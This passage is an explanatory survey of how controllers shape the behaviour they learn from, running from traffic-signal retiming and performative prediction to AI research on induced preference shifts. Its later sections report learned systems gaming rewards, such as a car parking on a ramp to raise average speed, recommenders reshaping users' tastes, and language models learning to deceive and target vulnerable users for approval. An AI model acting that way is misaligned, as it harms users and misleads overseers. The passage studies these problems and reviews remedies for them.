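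In other places, residents have put up fake detour signs or tried to trick the apps. Reporting a nonexistent crash is a form of strategic classification that takes only a few taps on a phone. A service can check the report against the speed of phones passing the reported location, but this works badly on quiet streets, where few phones pass. Ignoring reports from such streets would stop the trick, but the service would also miss real crashes there and keep sending drivers toward them.

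## Retraining a controller on behavior it has caused

Traffic departments, electricity suppliers and navigation companies usually keep adjusting their policies using new data, which reflect how people responded to the previous version. Retraining helps somewhat because it bases the controller's policy on current behavior. But a series of apparent improvements can also lead to a policy that is worse than one the controller used earlier. Traffic engineers described this problem in the 1970s, and machine-learning researchers have studied a general version of it since 2020.

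### Retiming signals after drivers reroute

Webster's influential 1958 model for timing traffic signals takes traffic flows as given. Engineers derived a rule from it that divides green time so that each road into a junction runs equally close to capacity. In 1974 Allsop pointed out that the timing also changes the flows, as Evers and Proost (2014) recount in *Optimizing Intersections*. One response was to calculate the best timing for the current flows, then the routes drivers would choose under that timing, and to repeat both calculations with the new flows until the timing and routes stopped changing.

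Something similar happens on real streets when a city retimes its signals every few years or installs signals that respond to traffic. *Traffic Equilibrium with Responsive Traffic Control* treats the alternating procedure both as a way to calculate an equilibrium and as a highly idealized model of how drivers and signals adjust to each other from day to day.

Maher and Akçelik (1975) showed in *The re-distributional Effects of an area Traffic Control Policy* that continually optimizing signal plans can gradually make a network worse. Smith (1979) found in *Traffic control and route-choice; a simple example* that Webster's method could severely reduce the number of cars a network can carry.

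*The influence of cost assumptions on properties of the combined assignment control problem* (van Vuren, 1990) uses a small road network that illustrates how this happens. A narrow road through a town can carry 2,000 cars an hour if its light is always green. A bypass can carry 4,000 but takes about 11 seconds longer to drive. The two roads meet at a traffic signal with a 60-second cycle.

Suppose 1,900 cars an hour make the trip, half of them on each road. The town road is twice as busy as the bypass relative to its width, so Webster's rule gives it two-thirds of the green time. Its light is then red for 20 seconds in each cycle, and the bypass light for 40. The town road is also shorter, so drivers switch to it, and the rule gives it even more green time at the next retiming.

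| Cars on the town road | Cars on the bypass | Green time for the town road | Most cars the junction can pass in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 950 | 67% | 2,667 |
| 1,425 | 475 | 86% | 2,286 |
| 1,900 | 0 | 100% | 2,000 |

The junction could pass 4,000 cars an hour if the bypass had all the green, but it ends up passing 2,000. If traffic later grows beyond that, a queue will build up on the town road while the wider bypass stands empty.

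Signals that minimize total delay can fail in the same way, as Smith (2009) explains in *Intelligent Control of Urban Road Networks*. Suppose drivers have settled so that both routes take equally long. The town road is shorter, so its drivers must be waiting longer at the signal. If there are also more of them, giving them extra green time reduces total delay, as long as nobody changes route. But drivers then switch to the town road, and the same argument justifies giving it even more green time. Each step reduces delay for the traffic the engineer measured, but delay rises once drivers respond.

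*A note on traffic assignment and signal timings in a signal-controlled road network* (Dickson, 1981) gives another simple example, in which alternating between retiming signals and rerouting traffic can leave a network performing worse than before. Evers and Proost describe this result as total cost rising during the procedure.

Traffic can become unbalanced even when the roads are identical. Smith analyzed two identical routes under a signal-timing rule that keeps both equally close to capacity. In light traffic, an even split is stable. Above a certain volume, it becomes unstable, and a small imbalance grows until one route has nearly all the cars and nearly all the green time.

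These examples are extreme because drivers have only two routes and one signal. Van Vuren also simulated Weetwood, a suburb of Leeds with 17 signalized junctions, and found smaller effects. With observed traffic, total travel time under Webster's rule was about 2 percent longer than under signals that minimize delay. With 20 percent more traffic, it was up to 19 percent longer. Two runs that began with different timings also ended about 8 percent apart, though part of that gap may be because the calculation had not fully settled.

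### Smith's P0 rule

Smith proposed a different rule, called P0, which aims to keep a network's capacity high. For each road into a junction, let s be the number of cars an hour it could pass under constant green, and d the current wait per car. P0 adjusts the green times until

s₁ × d₁ = s₂ × d₂.

The bypass is twice as wide as the town road, so P0 makes drivers wait twice as long on the town road as on the bypass. In light traffic the waits are short, and everyone takes the town road. Once the waits reach about 22 seconds on the town road and 11 on the bypass, the difference equals the extra time it takes to drive the bypass, and drivers move to it as traffic grows further. At very high volumes they all use the bypass, and close to 4,000 cars an hour get through the junction.

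P0 uses current waits and road widths, without forecasting where drivers will go, and weights them so that rerouting tends to fill the wider road. Smith, Liu and Mounce (2015) proved in *Traffic control and route choice; capacity maximization and stability* that, under natural conditions, if a network can carry the demand, rerouting and retiming with P0 never push it beyond its capacity. Liu and Smith (2015) showed that drivers and P0 signals also settle close to a consistent pattern when delays follow a simple formula, whereas the equal-saturation rule may not settle. Their model leaves out queues long enough to block the previous junction.

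In Weetwood, travel times under P0 were 2 to 3 percent longer than under delay minimization. P0's protective benefit appeared only when van Vuren let traffic grow steadily. Webster's rule then failed at slightly more than 1.2 times the observed traffic and delay minimization at 1.23 times, while P0 handled somewhat more.

P0 can also settle on the worse of two patterns. Satsukawa, Iryo and colleagues (2025), in *Adjustment process of decentralised signal control policies with route choices*, calculated every equilibrium on a two-route network. At some moderate levels of traffic, several equilibria were stable, with different total travel times. The equilibrium drivers reached depended on whether traffic had risen or fallen to that level. The same signals and number of cars could therefore produce different total travel times before and after rush hour.

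### Performative prediction

In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt set out a general theory of this kind of feedback in *Performative Prediction*. They developed it for predictive models, such as those a bank uses to estimate who will repay a loan, but it also fits controllers. The designer chooses settings θ, and the *distribution map*, D(θ), gives the data that will appear once a model with those settings is in use. It plays the same role as the population response b(π).

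Two kinds of policy then deserve the word "best":

- A *stable policy* is the best policy for the behavior it has itself produced. No other policy π′ gives J(π′, b(π)) higher than J(π, b(π)), so retraining leaves π unchanged.
- The *anticipating optimum* is the policy with the highest J(π, b(π)), which counts the response to each possible policy. The literature calls it performatively optimal.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable policy if the population doesn't respond too strongly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's later survey, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, gives the condition as

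ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the *sensitivity* of the response, which limits how far the data move, on average, when the settings change by one unit. The *strong convexity* of the loss, γ, measures how sharply the loss curves upward as the settings move away from their best values. If it curves sharply, new data shift its lowest point only a little. The *smoothness*, β, limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change by one unit.

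A change of one unit in the settings therefore moves the data by at most ε, which moves the best settings by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is less than 1, each round of retraining makes a smaller change than the last. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that convergence is not guaranteed if any one of the three assumptions fails.

### Convergence to a worse policy

Suppose θ is the green time that a controller gives a main road and q is the traffic there, both in convenient units. More green attracts more traffic:

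q = 4 + 0.5θ.

The controller tries to minimize the loss

(q − θ)² + θ².

The first term penalizes a mismatch between traffic and green time, and the second penalizes taking green time from the cross street. For any fixed q, the best choice is θ = q/2. The slope of the loss in θ is 4θ − 2q, so γ is 4 and β is 2. The sensitivity is 0.5, which is less than γ/β = 2, so retraining must converge, and each round should reduce the distance to the stable policy by three-quarters.

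| Round of retraining | Green time | Loss predicted from current traffic | Loss after traffic responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | – | 16 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 13 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 13.8 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 13.8 | 14.1 |
| Eventually | 2.67 | 14.2 | 14.2 |

The theorem holds, but only the first round of retraining helps. Each later round is predicted to lower the loss but raises it instead. The predictions become more accurate as the results get worse, so an engineer who checked only their accuracy would conclude that retraining was working.

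To find the anticipating optimum, the designer puts the response into the loss before minimizing it:

(4 − 0.5θ)² + θ².

The loss reaches its minimum of 12.8 at θ = 1.6. The main road then attracts 4.8 units of traffic instead of 5.33, so the controller lowers its loss partly by attracting fewer drivers, which may or may not be good for drivers.

Retraining would not keep a controller at this optimum. Judging by data collected with traffic at 4.8, a green time of 2.4 would lower the loss to 11.5. If an engineer makes the change, traffic grows and the loss rises to 13.6. Further retraining then brings the green time back to 2.67.

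At 2.67, by contrast, the data give no reason to change anything. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. An engineer can use data collected while a policy is running to confirm that it is stable. To confirm that it is the anticipating optimum, she would also need to know how people would behave under every alternative. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* notes that finding the optimum is also usually much harder than finding a stable point, because the search must explore the whole distribution map.

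The difference between the two policies depends on how strongly traffic responds to green time. If each unit of green attracted only 0.1 units of traffic, the stable policy would have a loss of 8.86 and the anticipating optimum 8.84, so retraining would be enough. If each unit attracted 2.4, the condition would fail, and retraining would raise the green time from 0 to 2, 4.4, 7.3 and so on until it reached some physical limit. Jiang and colleagues' method for retiming signals from each day's traffic is designed to find a stable policy, so its value also depends on how many trips an extra second of green attracts.

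The basic theory assumes that a policy always produces the same data, whatever policy came before it. This assumption fails for Satsukawa and colleagues' signals and for people who take years to move house or buy a car. If an engineer retrains every month, the data will reflect most of the route changes the last policy caused but few of the moves or car purchases. The settings may appear to have converged long before the population has finished responding.

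### Policies that act over time

A signal controller chooses an action every few seconds, and each choice affects later queues. Reinforcement learning describes such a problem as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states (such as queue lengths), a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward. The theory normally treats the probabilities and the reward as fixed.

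In *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Debmalya Mandal, Stelios Triantafyllou and Goran Radanovic let both the rewards and the transition probabilities depend on the policy in use. For example, more drivers will take the main street once they learn that it gets long green lights, so the same green in response to the same queue leaves more cars waiting than it did before. Mandal and colleagues define stable and optimal policies much as Perdomo's team did, and they give an example in which the optimal policy gets more reward than a stable one.

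Repeated retraining provably converges to an approximately stable policy under two restrictions. The first is that the program adds a penalty to the reward, called regularization. The penalty makes the best policy change gradually when the environment changes, much as strong convexity does in the green-time example. A more responsive population requires a heavier penalty, which pulls the policy further from what the designer wanted.

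The other restriction is that the program must treat every state separately. A junction with four approaches and up to 20 waiting cars on each has 194,481 possible states. Three such junctions together have about seven quadrillion, far too many to list.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024), by Mandal and Radanovic, relaxes the second restriction. It describes states by a limited set of features and assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. Retraining with a penalty again converges to a stable policy, and the paper bounds how far that policy can be from the anticipating optimum. A traffic engineer using this result would need to find features in which congestion behaves linearly, which is hard because delay rises steeply near capacity.

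*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that learning programs with low *regret* reach stability. Regret is the loss that a program accumulates beyond that of the best single setting in hindsight. The result holds even for some common losses that are convex but not strongly convex, for which nobody had found a method with a guarantee. It also extends to several learners that influence the same population, as competing navigation services do, and to environments with memory.

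However, low regret doesn't lead to the anticipating optimum, because the comparison in hindsight uses the data that actually appeared, and a different setting would have produced different data. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses how to reach that optimum directly. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether a controller returns to a stable policy only after small disturbances or from any starting point. This matters for signals because the even split between Smith's two identical routes is stable in light traffic but breaks down after a large enough disturbance.

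### When the controller moves first

Traffic researchers have looked for the anticipating optimum since the 1980s by treating signal timing as a problem with two levels:

- At the upper level, the controller chooses the policy π that gives the highest J(π, b).
- At the lower level, b is the pattern that drivers settle into under π.

Evers and Proost credit Fisk (1984) with first describing this as a Stackelberg game. Researchers apply the same model to navigation services that guide some of the traffic. Yagar and Yang (1995) extended the two-level approach to congested networks, where queues at the signals also affect drivers' routes.

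The best policy at the upper level may be to slow some drivers down. In Braess's original example, every trip takes 92 units of time with the new link and 83 without it. Smith calculates that adding a delay of 13 to the link brings every trip back to 83, because nobody uses the link any more. A controller that took current routes as fixed would remove the delay.

Small adjustments often fail to find such a policy. In the network with the town road and the bypass, suppose all 1,900 cars use the town road and it has all the green time. By Webster's formula, the average wait is about 15 seconds. If the bypass had all the green time and all the cars, the wait plus the extra driving time would total about 11 seconds. But moving just 1.2 seconds of green to the bypass raises the wait on the town road to 26 seconds. The bypass is still slower because its light is almost always red, so nobody switches.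 A program that tests small changes would reject this one and keep the original timing.

Evers and Proost found that the best policy can be just as extreme at other intersections. They consider two routes that cross at a signal, only one of which slows down as more people use it. Suppose a tram trip takes 30 minutes however many people ride, plus an average wait of one minute where the tram crosses a congested road. If people use both routes, driving must also take 31 minutes, or some would switch to the faster route. Closing the road would let the tram through without stopping, so everyone's trip would take 30 minutes. The result assumes that travelers are identical, care only about time and money, and make the same number of trips whatever the policy. It doesn't hold if both routes can get congested or if the city can charge a toll.

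Larger networks also require more computation. To evaluate a policy, a program must first calculate where drivers will settle, and there may be several answers. Smith wrote in 2009 that no reliable automatic procedure yet existed for finding a change in signal settings that was certain to help once drivers had responded.

The answer also depends on how well the designer knows the response. In the green-time example, anticipation helps only if her estimate of the response is reasonably good. Suppose she believes each unit of green time attracts 0.9 units of traffic, when the true figure is 0.5. She will choose a green time of 0.4, and the loss will be 14.6. Ordinary retraining would have reached a loss of 14.2. If she had ignored the response and set the green time only once, from traffic measured at the start, the loss would have been 13.

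Bracale, Somerstep and colleagues (2025) show by example in *Microfoundation Inference for Strategic Prediction* that there is no limit to how badly a model can perform when its designer misjudges how hard it is for people to change a measurement the model relies on. If the change is easy enough, a model that tries to anticipate people's behavior does worse than one that ignores the measurement. Bracale and colleagues therefore use data collected before and after people encounter a model to estimate how hard such changes are.

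Such data are harder to obtain than they may seem. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) proved in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that one cannot, in general, determine the effect of a model's predictions from that model's records alone if it always makes the same prediction in the same circumstances. Similarly, if a signal controller always gives a long green when the queue is long, nobody can tell from its logs whether the long greens attract cars or merely coincide with heavy traffic. Varying the green times at random would distinguish the two, but day-to-day variation would reveal only the quick responses, as with Google's experiment on alternating days.

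### Britain's variable-demand appraisals

Road planners have a practical method for part of this problem. Until the 1990s, British appraisals usually assumed a fixed trip matrix, the same table of trips with or without the new road. The government asked an advisory committee, SACTRA, to examine whether roads generate traffic. According to Hansard (1994), the parliamentary record, one reason was that spreading congestion had increased the number of cases in which a road scheme might have drawbacks as well as benefits.

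SACTRA's 1994 report argued for taking more account of changes in where and when people travel. *Induced Traffic and Economic Appraisal* records that the transport department accepted the need to let the trip matrix vary when assessing major schemes. The Department for Transport's guidance now has a separate unit on this kind of modeling, *TAG unit M2-1 variable demand modelling*.

A variable-demand model alternates between calculating the travel times that a given number of trips would cause and calculating how many trips people would make at those times. In the one-road example with the improved signals, 5,000 trips an hour would take 30 minutes each. At 30 minutes, 6,000 people would want to travel, but that many trips would take 34 minutes each, and then only 5,200 people would want to travel. The estimates swing above and below the answer, 5,556, and approach it slowly. If the modeler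 instead moves halfway toward each new estimate, the successive values are 5,000, 5,500, 5,550 and 5,555.

With the more responsive population, whose limit is 37 − 0.4Q minutes, the simple procedure fails. At 30 minutes, 17,500 people would want to travel, the trip would then take 80 minutes, and the next estimate of travelers would be below zero. Moving only a tenth of the way to each new estimate gives 6,250 travelers and then 6,125, close to the correct 6,136. As with retraining, a strong response can prevent convergence, but here the swings occur inside a computer, and the modeler can take smaller steps.

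The modeler also needs a test for when to stop. A natural test compares the trips used to calculate travel times with the trips people would make at those times. In the first example, the gap is 20 percent at the start, 1.8 percent after one half-step and 0.2 percent after two. The gap has to be small compared with the effect of the scheme. If a road improvement changes travel by half a percent, a remaining gap of 1 percent could produce an apparent benefit that is only calculation error.

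Allowing demand to vary can change whether a road scheme looks worthwhile. VTPI, a Canadian transport research institute, quotes SACTRA's warning that leaving out even a small amount of induced traffic can make a scheme look more valuable than it is. *Litman Generated Traffic Paper*, a summary sent to a transport mailing list, cites calculations for moderately congested roads in which holding demand fixed overstated the benefits by 20 to 50 percent. A scheme with estimated benefits 1.3 times its costs would fail to cover those costs if the overstatement were more than 30 percent.

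In the one-road example, an 11 percent increase in trips reduces the gain to travelers from 417 hours to 244. If the new signals cost the equivalent of 300 hours, they would pass an appraisal with a fixed matrix but fail one with variable demand.

An appraisal of this kind solves the lower level of the two-level problem separately for each scheme. Planners can then compare how each scheme would perform once people have responded to it, a comparison that retraining never makes. They usually compare only a few designs, though, and a signal controller may have millions of possible settings. The comparison also depends on how they assume people will respond.

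## Rewards that improve when people are deterred or influenced

In the earlier examples, predictions went wrong because the designer overlooked how people would respond. A controller that accounts for their response can cause a different problem by choosing a policy because it drives people away, which improves the controller's reward but leaves travelers worse off.

### A wait that the reward does not count

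In the one-road example with R at 4, 5,000 people an hour travel and each trip takes 35 minutes. Suppose the controller can hold cars at the entrance, and its reward counts only the time drivers spend on the road itself. If it makes everyone wait 10 minutes, a trip costs each traveler 20 + 5Q minutes, and traffic settles where

20 + 5Q = 60 − 5Q.

This gives Q = 4, so 4,000 people an hour travel. They spend 30 minutes on the road and 40 minutes in all.

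| | No change | 10-minute wait | Better signals (R = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips per hour | 5,000 | 4,000 | 5,556 |
| Minutes per trip that the reward counts | 35 | 30 | 32.2 |
| Minutes per trip, including the wait | 35 | 40 | 32.2 |
| Total time that the reward counts (hours, for each hour of traffic) | 2,917 | 2,000 | 2,984 |
| Gain to travelers (hours, for each hour of traffic) | – | −375 | 244 |

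A controller that minimizes the average counted time would choose the wait over the better signals. If it minimized the total instead, it would even rank the better signals below no change. Each further minute of waiting cuts the average counted time by half a minute, until the wait reaches 50 minutes and nobody travels.

A designer who assumed demand would stay at 5,000 would see no benefit in the wait, because the counted time would stay at 35 minutes. The fixed-demand assumption caused errors in many other examples, but here it would protect travelers. Counting the wait would also protect them if the reward were based on average time, which would rise to 40 minutes, but not if it were based on total time. The total would still fall, to 2,667 hours, because a thousand people would have given up their trips.

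Deterring drivers is not always wasteful. A toll that people disliked as much as a 10-minute wait would reduce traffic equally and leave travelers worse off by the same 375 hours. Unlike the wait, which gives nobody anything in return, the toll would raise money worth 667 hours, which the city could spend on the people who lost out.

### When a learning system would find such a policy

Training leads to a policy like this only if the reward depends on how people respond and their response can affect training. The response can do this if it happens within the planning horizon, the period over which the controller adds up rewards, or during a wider procedure that tests controllers and keeps the best.

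In most of the signal simulations described earlier, the same number of cars arrives however well the signals work, so a controller trained in them can't learn that waiting deters people. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, travelers can stay at home. The controller's reward there also counts the value of trips, but if the reward were average delay instead, a controller that planned over several weeks could learn to keep travelers away. Methods that search for the anticipating optimum are designed to look for such effects. *Performative Prediction* reviews some that try small changes to the current policy, then move it in whichever direction lowers the loss after people have responded.

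A controller can also exploit waiting time that its reward doesn't count when drivers have no choice but to wait. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars regulate the flow of human drivers. The reward was average speed, which normally goes with short commutes. A car trained on this reward stopped on the entrance ramp and stayed there. This kept average speed high, but total commuting time was longer than if the car had driven like an ordinary person.

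The choice of training method can matter as much as the reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for any change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. Such a change may be welcome, as when a collision warning prevents collisions. In the paper's terms, an incentive is *present* if some behavior would raise the reward, and *revealed* if the algorithm would learn that behavior given enough capacity and experience. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*.

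They tested this with a small game in which a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on its own previous choice:

| | Cooperated last round | Defected last round |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates now | 0 | −1 |
| Defects now | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. The researchers set the program to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should always defect. Cooperation here stands for accepting a loss now to change the conditions the program will face later, which the designer doesn't want.

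Programs that learned by a simple method defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many copies of a program, regularly replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent, and randomly adjusts their learning settings. Many programs now cooperated, although the reward had not changed. Programs that happened to cooperate had improved their own conditions by the time they were compared, so the procedure made more copies of them. Cooperation was more common with larger populations and more frequent comparisons.

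Even a program without this selection step could fail. In three of five runs, a program using Q-learning, a standard method, kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. It usually repeated its last choice, so most of its data came from cooperating after cooperating, which gave a reward of 0, or defecting after defecting, which gave −0.5. As a result, it estimated cooperation to be about as good as defection.

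A city could add a selection step without noticing. Suppose it runs different signal programs in several districts and every few months replaces them all with the one that had the least delay. Each program may plan only a minute ahead, but the comparison favors any program that has driven traffic out of its district.

#### Learned control on Interstate 24

*Real-World Deployment and Assessment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes 67 learned controllers that began setting speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville in March 2024. In six months they made about 35 million decisions, affecting 28 million trips. The learned policy set the limits up to 98 percent of the time, and safety guards overrode it the rest of the time.

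The researchers trained the controllers in a simulator, so drivers who later avoided the freeway could not have influenced that training. Engineers would lose this protection if they retrained the controllers on traffic from the freeway, or kept whichever version recorded the least delay. The deployment shows that learned control can work at this scale, but not whether such a controller would learn to deter drivers. The closest real case involves human engineers, who gave little weight to the waits at Minnesota's ramps.

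### Changing what people want

Recommender systems, which choose the articles or videos people see, can improve their scores by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict or by changing what the remaining users like. Krueger and colleagues simulated both effects with a news service. The simulated users became more interested in any topic the service showed them, and they used the service more or less often depending on how much they liked the top article.

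Population-based training made the simulated recommenders more accurate, but it also changed users' interests more and shifted the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up the whole audience. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60 percent, so less accurate ones apparently could not exploit the effect. The simulation had these user responses built in, so it shows how a training method can amplify them but doesn't measure how strong they are in real readers.

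*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared recommenders that plan ahead with ones that consider only the next choice. Simulated users with certain tastes were more predictable, and so easier to engage. The recommenders that planned ahead moved most users toward those tastes, and the others did so too, but less.

The far-sighted recommender scored higher when its choices were judged by users' tastes at the time (7.49 against 5.71), but lower when they were judged by the tastes users started with (−0.08 against 1.99). A company that measured only current engagement would have seen a clear improvement. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which manipulation would increase the recommender's reward, and they note that not every real service has this property.

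### Whose judgment should count

When a system can change what people want, its designer has to decide which of their wants the reward should reflect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process so that a person's reward function can change, including as a result of the system's actions.

In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob dislikes the first one, giving it a reward of −100, but it turns him into a believer who values each later one at 100. A system rewarded for Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would be unhappy as one. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into a life he dislikes.

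The paper compares eight possible objectives:

| Whose judgment the reward uses | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please, as with Bob |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so converting Bob pays even in one step |
| The person at the start | People cannot change their minds, and Derek becomes an unhappy poet |
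| The person as they would have become without the system | The system cannot help people improve on that path, and may still push Derek into poetry |
| The person at each moment, provided that the system does not alter how their wants develop | Often the system can do little or nothing |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | The system may choose clickbait, and cannot carry out useful long plans |
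| One version of the person that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose that version, and the system may still turn the person into another |
| Every version the person could become, each of which must do at least as well as without the system | If the versions disagree enough, only doing nothing is acceptable |

Objectives that forbid influence are too strict for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, which people use because they want to change. But a designer who allows some influence has to specify which kinds are legitimate, and mathematics alone can't determine that. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe good or bad influence, depending on the situation they represent.

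Similarly, suppose a city makes driving slower, and some drivers take up cycling and come to prefer it. The policy helped them by their new preferences but was a nuisance by their old ones. If a policy had to benefit everyone by both their old and new preferences, one committed driver could block it.

The examples in the paper are tiny and artificial, so they prove that each objective can fail, but not that it would fail often. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that ignoring influence is a solution, since systems that interact with people will affect their preferences whether or not the designer models that influence.

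### Training on users' approval

Chatbots offer more direct evidence because developers can train them on ratings from users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. When only 2 percent of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A test on a few dozen ordinary users would probably have missed the problem.

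*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes language models that a company repeatedly improved while the public used them. The developers trained other models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, but concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery was common, and seldom did so when the chatbot asked a clarifying question. Training on the predictions would therefore have favored flattery and long answers over useful questions, so the developers used them only as one of several scores for ranking possible replies.

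People may also approve of conversations that are bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real chatbot conversations for their potential to undermine a person's ability to judge and act for themselves. Those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of positive ratings than average. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply. The incentive to produce such conversations may therefore exist in real data, but the result doesn't show that a deployed model has learned to exploit it.

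Developers are also building users' reactions into training more explicitly. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026), a model learns to predict how a user with a given history will react to a recommended item. It then adds the predicted reaction to the history and can predict the next one. Training therefore includes part of the user's response, which a recommender rewarded for engagement could learn to exploit.

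### Shorter horizons

The simplest remedy is to shorten the controller's planning horizon so that it ends before people respond. If a signal controller optimizes only over the next five minutes, a driver who takes the bus next week doesn't increase its reward. Drivers who see a long queue and turn away at once still could.

Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper explains why earlier researchers disagreed about shortening the horizon as a remedy. A shorter horizon rules out slow forms of influence and leaves less time for any influence to increase the reward, but it also hides long-term harms. For example, clickbait gets more clicks today but makes users trust the service less later, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid it. Krueger and colleagues also found that a selection step can undo the effect of a short horizon.

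They proposed *context swapping*, which regularly moves each program to a different copy of the environment, so that another program inherits the changes it made. In the city with several districts, the signal programs would rotate among the districts. Swapping greatly reduced the unwanted behavior in the small tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

*MONA* (2025) keeps the short horizon but adds an overseer, who rates each action by how much it seems to improve future prospects. The program maximizes its immediate reward plus this rating. It can therefore learn useful long-term behavior, but it gains nothing from a long plan whose steps the overseer doesn't recognize as useful. For ramp meters, an engineer could give low ratings to actions that build up long queues, but only if the engineer looks at the ramps as well as the freeway.

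### Ignoring effects that pass through people's behavior

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) lets the controller plan ahead but removes some effects from its reward. The paper calls a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. A *path-specific objective* counts all of an action's effects on the reward except those that pass through the delicate part.

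In their illustration, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. Under the path-specific objective, the designer treats the person's position as delicate and calculates the reward as if that position never changed. Pushing the person then earns nothing, so the robot goes the long way. But if the person falls into the river by accident, the robot will take the short way.

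The calculation needs a baseline for what the delicate part would otherwise have been. The designer can freeze that part at its present value, use a rule for how it normally develops, or simulate it under a trusted policy. For a road where people decide whether to travel, freezing their decisions gives J(π, b₀), the same quantity as the fixed-demand assumption. With trips held at 5,000, the counted time is 35 minutes with or without the wait, so imposing the wait doesn't improve the controller's reward.

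But a controller that ignores how people respond can't predict induced demand. The designer can let it predict changes of route and ignore only decisions about whether to travel. It could then predict Braess's paradox, but it couldn't ignore the 1,000 people whom the wait deters and still predict the 556 whom better signals attract, because both groups are deciding whether to travel.

A city could train the controller with fixed demand, then use a separate variable-demand forecast to decide whether to install it. The forecast would show the extra traffic, but only after training, when the controller could no longer choose settings to suit it. If engineers trained hundreds of controllers and installed the one with the lowest forecast delay, their selection would restore the incentive that training with fixed demand had removed. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*,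 report a related dilemma described by the philosopher Khosrowi. Modelers who welcome their influence on people may undermine their models' credibility, while those who try to cancel it may lose its benefits.

Removing the incentive to influence people also doesn't remove the influence. Farquhar and colleagues reran Krueger's news simulation and treated users' interests as delicate. Interests drifted less, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but they still drifted because simulated users came to like whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed users' interests somewhat. The method is safe only if accidental influence is mostly harmless, which Farquhar and colleagues consider hard to prove. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone generally can't determine the effects that the method needs to separate, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

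### Penalizing change

A designer can instead subtract a penalty when people's behavior or preferences move away from a baseline. Carroll and colleagues did this in a 2022 study, using both the tastes users started with and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations as baselines. The penalty lowered a far-sighted recommender's score for current engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. It raised the recommender's score from −0.08 to 6.21 when its choices were judged by users' original tastes, and from −1.09 to 4.57 when they were judged by the tastes users would have developed under random recommendations.

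A real company can't observe users' tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from past choices. When they trained an unpenalized recommender on users simulated by this model, the model estimated the recommender's combined score at 7.17, but the true score was 3.36. The model still correctly ranked the penalized recommender higher.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues penalize a new policy for differing from a trusted one in how often it leads to each combination of situation and action. In their tests, including the traffic simulation, this penalty prevented the worst failures and still let the new policy improve on the trusted one. Penalizing differences in actions alone was harder to tune, because a small change in a policy's actions can lead to very different situations.

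Penalizing changes in road use could harm the travelers the penalty is supposed to protect. Suppose the city installs the better signals and penalizes any change in the number of trips. Faster travel would attract 556 more people an hour, so the controller would have an incentive to deter them. A 5-minute wait at the entrance would keep trips at exactly 5,000. The counted time, which excludes that wait, would be 30 minutes, as a fixed-demand forecast had predicted, but each traveler would still spend 35 minutes and gain nothing from the new signals. A path-specific objective avoids this problem because it gives the controller no incentive to change the number of trips or to preserve it.

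### Limiting the power to steer

The last remedy is to limit how much the controller can change people's behavior. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) defines a firm's *performative power* as the largest average change in people's data that the firm could cause with any available action. The paper proves that this power limits how much the firm can gain by steering people instead of just learning from existing data. An outsider can estimate a lower bound on this power from the measured effect of any single action, without knowing the firm's objective.

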